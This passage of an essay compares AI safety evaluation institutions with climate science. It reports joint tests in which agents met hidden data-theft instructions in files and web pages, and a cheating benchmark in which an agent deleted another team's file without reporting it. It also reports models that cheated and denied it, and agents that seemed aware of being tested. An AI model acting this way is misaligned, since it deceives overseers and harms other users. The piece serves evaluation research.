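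The clearest sign of the safety report's influence is indirect. In 2025 a group of experts advising California's governor, with Cuéllar among its leaders, used the safety report's risk categories in its own report on advanced AI. Later that year the state passed SB 53, a law that drew on the group's advice and requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Legislators had been working on such rules before the safety report's first edition appeared, so they might well have passed much the same law without it.

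The UN panel published its first report only in July 2026, so it has had little time to influence anyone. The IPCC's first assessment led to treaty negotiations within four months, but governments had been waiting for that report before they acted. Governments are not preparing an AI treaty that depends on the UN panel. The panel's next annual report is due at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The nearest equivalent to the climate negotiations will come after that report, when the meeting's chairs must try to get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance.

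## Shared tests and shared facilities for AI safety

Climate panels can compare dozens of models because the modeling groups run the same experiments and publish the results. Government testing bodies have begun trying something similar for AI. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Groups of members have run three joint exercises, the first just before the network's opening meeting that month. Members ran them mainly to learn how to test AI systems together, and less to find out which system did best.

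### One model, three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Public test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems, before debugging | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
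| School math problems, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap in math scores to limits on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final number. The reading scores differed because the American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it only basic instructions.

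All three institutes tested the same model, so the differences in their results came from how they measured it. Climate modelers in the 1980s also found disagreement when they compared radiation programs, but they were comparing different programs. A nine-point gap is larger than many of the gaps companies advertise between rival models.

The right reading score depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should spend time improving the instructions if they want to know the most a model can do, but probably not if they are interested in ordinary use. The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), sensibly tells testers to always grade answers in the same way but lets them adapt the instructions to each model when they are looking for its best performance.

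### Testing agents in nine languages

In the second exercise, in 2025, institutes from nine members checked whether safeguards work outside English. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English.

The same nine members then tested agents, as Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Some of the 156 tasks in each language were plainly malicious, such as making a fake identity. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data. Human reviewers passed one model on about 46 percent of tasks and the other on about 23 percent.

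Some of the failures behind these low scores were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to finish it. In English, agents made mistakes carrying out about 30 percent of harmless tasks. Lack of skill could also raise a score. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, thought that agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions only because they couldn't follow them in that language. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their grasp of the language improved.

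Two other AI models also graded the agents. They disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. This is a problem for anyone hoping to test many models quickly, since human grading is slow.

In a separate part of the exercise, British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles. They changed the instructions, the tools and other settings one at a time. Most changes made little difference, and the choice of puzzle set mattered most. Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

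Seah and colleagues did not name the models they tested, which makes their work harder to check. In their analysis, they report that Model E did worse when they made its answers more random, but in their summary they attribute this to Model F. An outsider trying to resolve the discrepancy would not know which models to run.

The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used some code from its testing center. In December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two months later, the US standards agency said its center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

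The network's guide, published in July 2026, covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out agents and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, so the members have so far agreed on the easier part. They plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### A public ranking of cheating

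The security startup Gray Swan has gone further in comparing models by name. On December 1, 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 78 reports on individual models and 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

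OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. Two other Google models cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its behavior.

Small differences in method are unlikely to explain such a wide spread, because one team ran all the models through the same scenarios. But the ranking may depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose. In July the UK's AI Security Institute had compared five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Testers would need to run the same models on both sets of tasks to learn whether a model that rarely cheats on one also rarely cheats on the other.

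### What CMIP has that these tests lack

CMIP puts its models' full output in a public archive. Gray Swan publishes the data behind its charts but keeps the test questions private. If the questions were public, developers could end up training on them, which would inflate their models' scores. Climate modelers face a milder form of this problem, since they know the temperature record and can adjust their models to match it.

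AI testers could still publish more. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a researchers' newsletter, argues that the field needs results for each test item instead of overall scores. Outsiders could use those results to find a broken puzzle like the one in the third exercise. Canada's institute also favors openness but would withhold material that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. When testers replace old questions with new ones, they could release the old ones along with every model's answers, with little harm to anyone except perhaps developers whose models did badly.

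CMIP also has a small set of compulsory experiments that has barely changed in decades, and AI has no equivalent. The joint exercises used different models and tasks each time, so Seah and colleagues could make only a rough comparison when they reported that agents did worse than chatbots had in the previous exercise.

Developer participation is the hardest thing to copy. Climate modeling groups run the CMIP experiments themselves because the results appear in IPCC reports and because they would run many of the experiments anyway. AI companies also test their own models, and these companies supply most public safety data (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)). But each company largely chooses its own tests, much as modeling groups did before 1989.

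Governments could require common tests, but the US government has preferred voluntary agreements. In August 2026, the White House finalized a framework for testing advanced models without publishing it or disclosing what it would measure (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders cannot criticize the framework's design as climate scientists can criticize CMIP's, because they cannot read it.

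Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then signed a commitment to independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have now agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors might see models that aren't public, which Gray Swan generally can't. But the companies would be paying the auditors, and if six auditors used six different methods, nobody could compare their results.

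A government center could set the common method if companies and other countries trusted it. That trust became harder to earn in November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that staff at the US testing center, formally an independent part of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to the White House.

### Computers for outside researchers

NCAR gave university scientists a computer that no department could afford, and the one it installed in 1966 was among the fastest in the world. Today's public computers for AI are far less powerful than the best private ones. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers time on computers that agencies and companies provide. The task force that planned the full version had asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million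 public supercomputer with 5,448 AI chips, in Bristol in July 2025.

That same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would have well over a million chips running by the end of the year:

1,000,000 ÷ 5,448 = about 184

Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI expected to have in 2025. This is only a rough comparison because the chips are not identical.

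The computing gap matters less for safety research than it seems, because outsiders don't need to train a leading model to study one. The institutes did most of their joint testing on open models, which a machine like Isambard-AI can easily run. Outsiders mainly lack access to the inner workings of the strongest closed models and to versions that companies have not released. More chips would not provide that access, so a counterpart to NCAR would have to negotiate it for its member universities as well as buy computers.

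Others have proposed a joint laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics center near Geneva. The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested one in *The New York Times* in 2017. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the comparison for a €20 billion plan to build several computing centers with about 100,000 chips each. The plan is meant to help European companies compete as well as to serve scientists, so it is closer to industrial policy than to CERN.

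*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers a joint laboratory only for safety research. It warns that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, and that those companies might not let it study their models. Meteorology departments also worried that NCAR would take their staff. The second problem is more serious, and NCAR didn't face it because nobody owned the atmosphere. But a joint laboratory set up like CERN, under a treaty among more than twenty countries, would have a clear advantage over NCAR because no single government could break it up.

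### How far the climate comparison goes

In a 2023 paper on managing AI risks, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that the world took decades to confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long." Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Reuters that year that everyone knows burning less carbon would limit warming, but it is not at all clear what to do about AI. That is a good reason to doubt that AI policy can follow climate policy. It is a weaker objection to copying how climate research is organized, because scientists need common experiments most when they don't know the answer.

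Private ownership is the most obvious obstacle. Climate modeling groups mostly belong to governments and universities and gain prestige by sharing, while AI companies have trade secrets to protect. Outside testers can still learn a lot. Gray Swan could measure how often a model cheats without owning it. Outside testing works less well for failures during development, like those at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

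AI also has nothing like the equations of fluid motion. A climate modeler can expect Newton's laws to hold on a warmer planet, even where a cloud formula might fail. Modelers made progress by running the same experiment on every model, even though their treatment of clouds was always partly guesswork. But the machine-learned climate models in AIMIP, which don't use the fluid equations, diverged once the oceans were warmer than in their training data. AI systems are generally built in much the same way, so a good test result may not carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

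Unlike the atmosphere, an AI agent may behave differently when it is being measured. In the third joint exercise, an agent that was told to create a fake identity for a social security application did so, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly." The testers found at least seven cases in English alone where an agent seemed to refer to being tested. Some arose because the simulated tools were unrealistic, which better design can fix, but others seemed unrelated to the tools. Testers can't assume that an agent is behaving normally just because it never mentions being tested. They can also study records of real use, where there is no test to detect.

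AI systems change too fast for tests to keep up. In December 2026, two OpenAI models beat the UK institute's hardest hacking test in its first round of use (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Climate models change too, but CMIP can keep the same experiments partly because climate sensitivity has no top score. A test with a maximum score stops being useful once most models reach it, so lasting AI tests would need either measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task an agent can complete, or rates of bad behavior that developers want to keep near zero.

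Finally, AI companies profit from the systems whose dangers they measure, whereas climate modelers did not sell fossil fuels. A modeler who admitted that a model's clouds were wrong might be embarrassed but would not lose customers. Scientists at AI companies can still do good work. Exxon's own researchers predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023. But the company emphasized doubt in public, so outsiders could not rely on it to tell them what its researchers had found.
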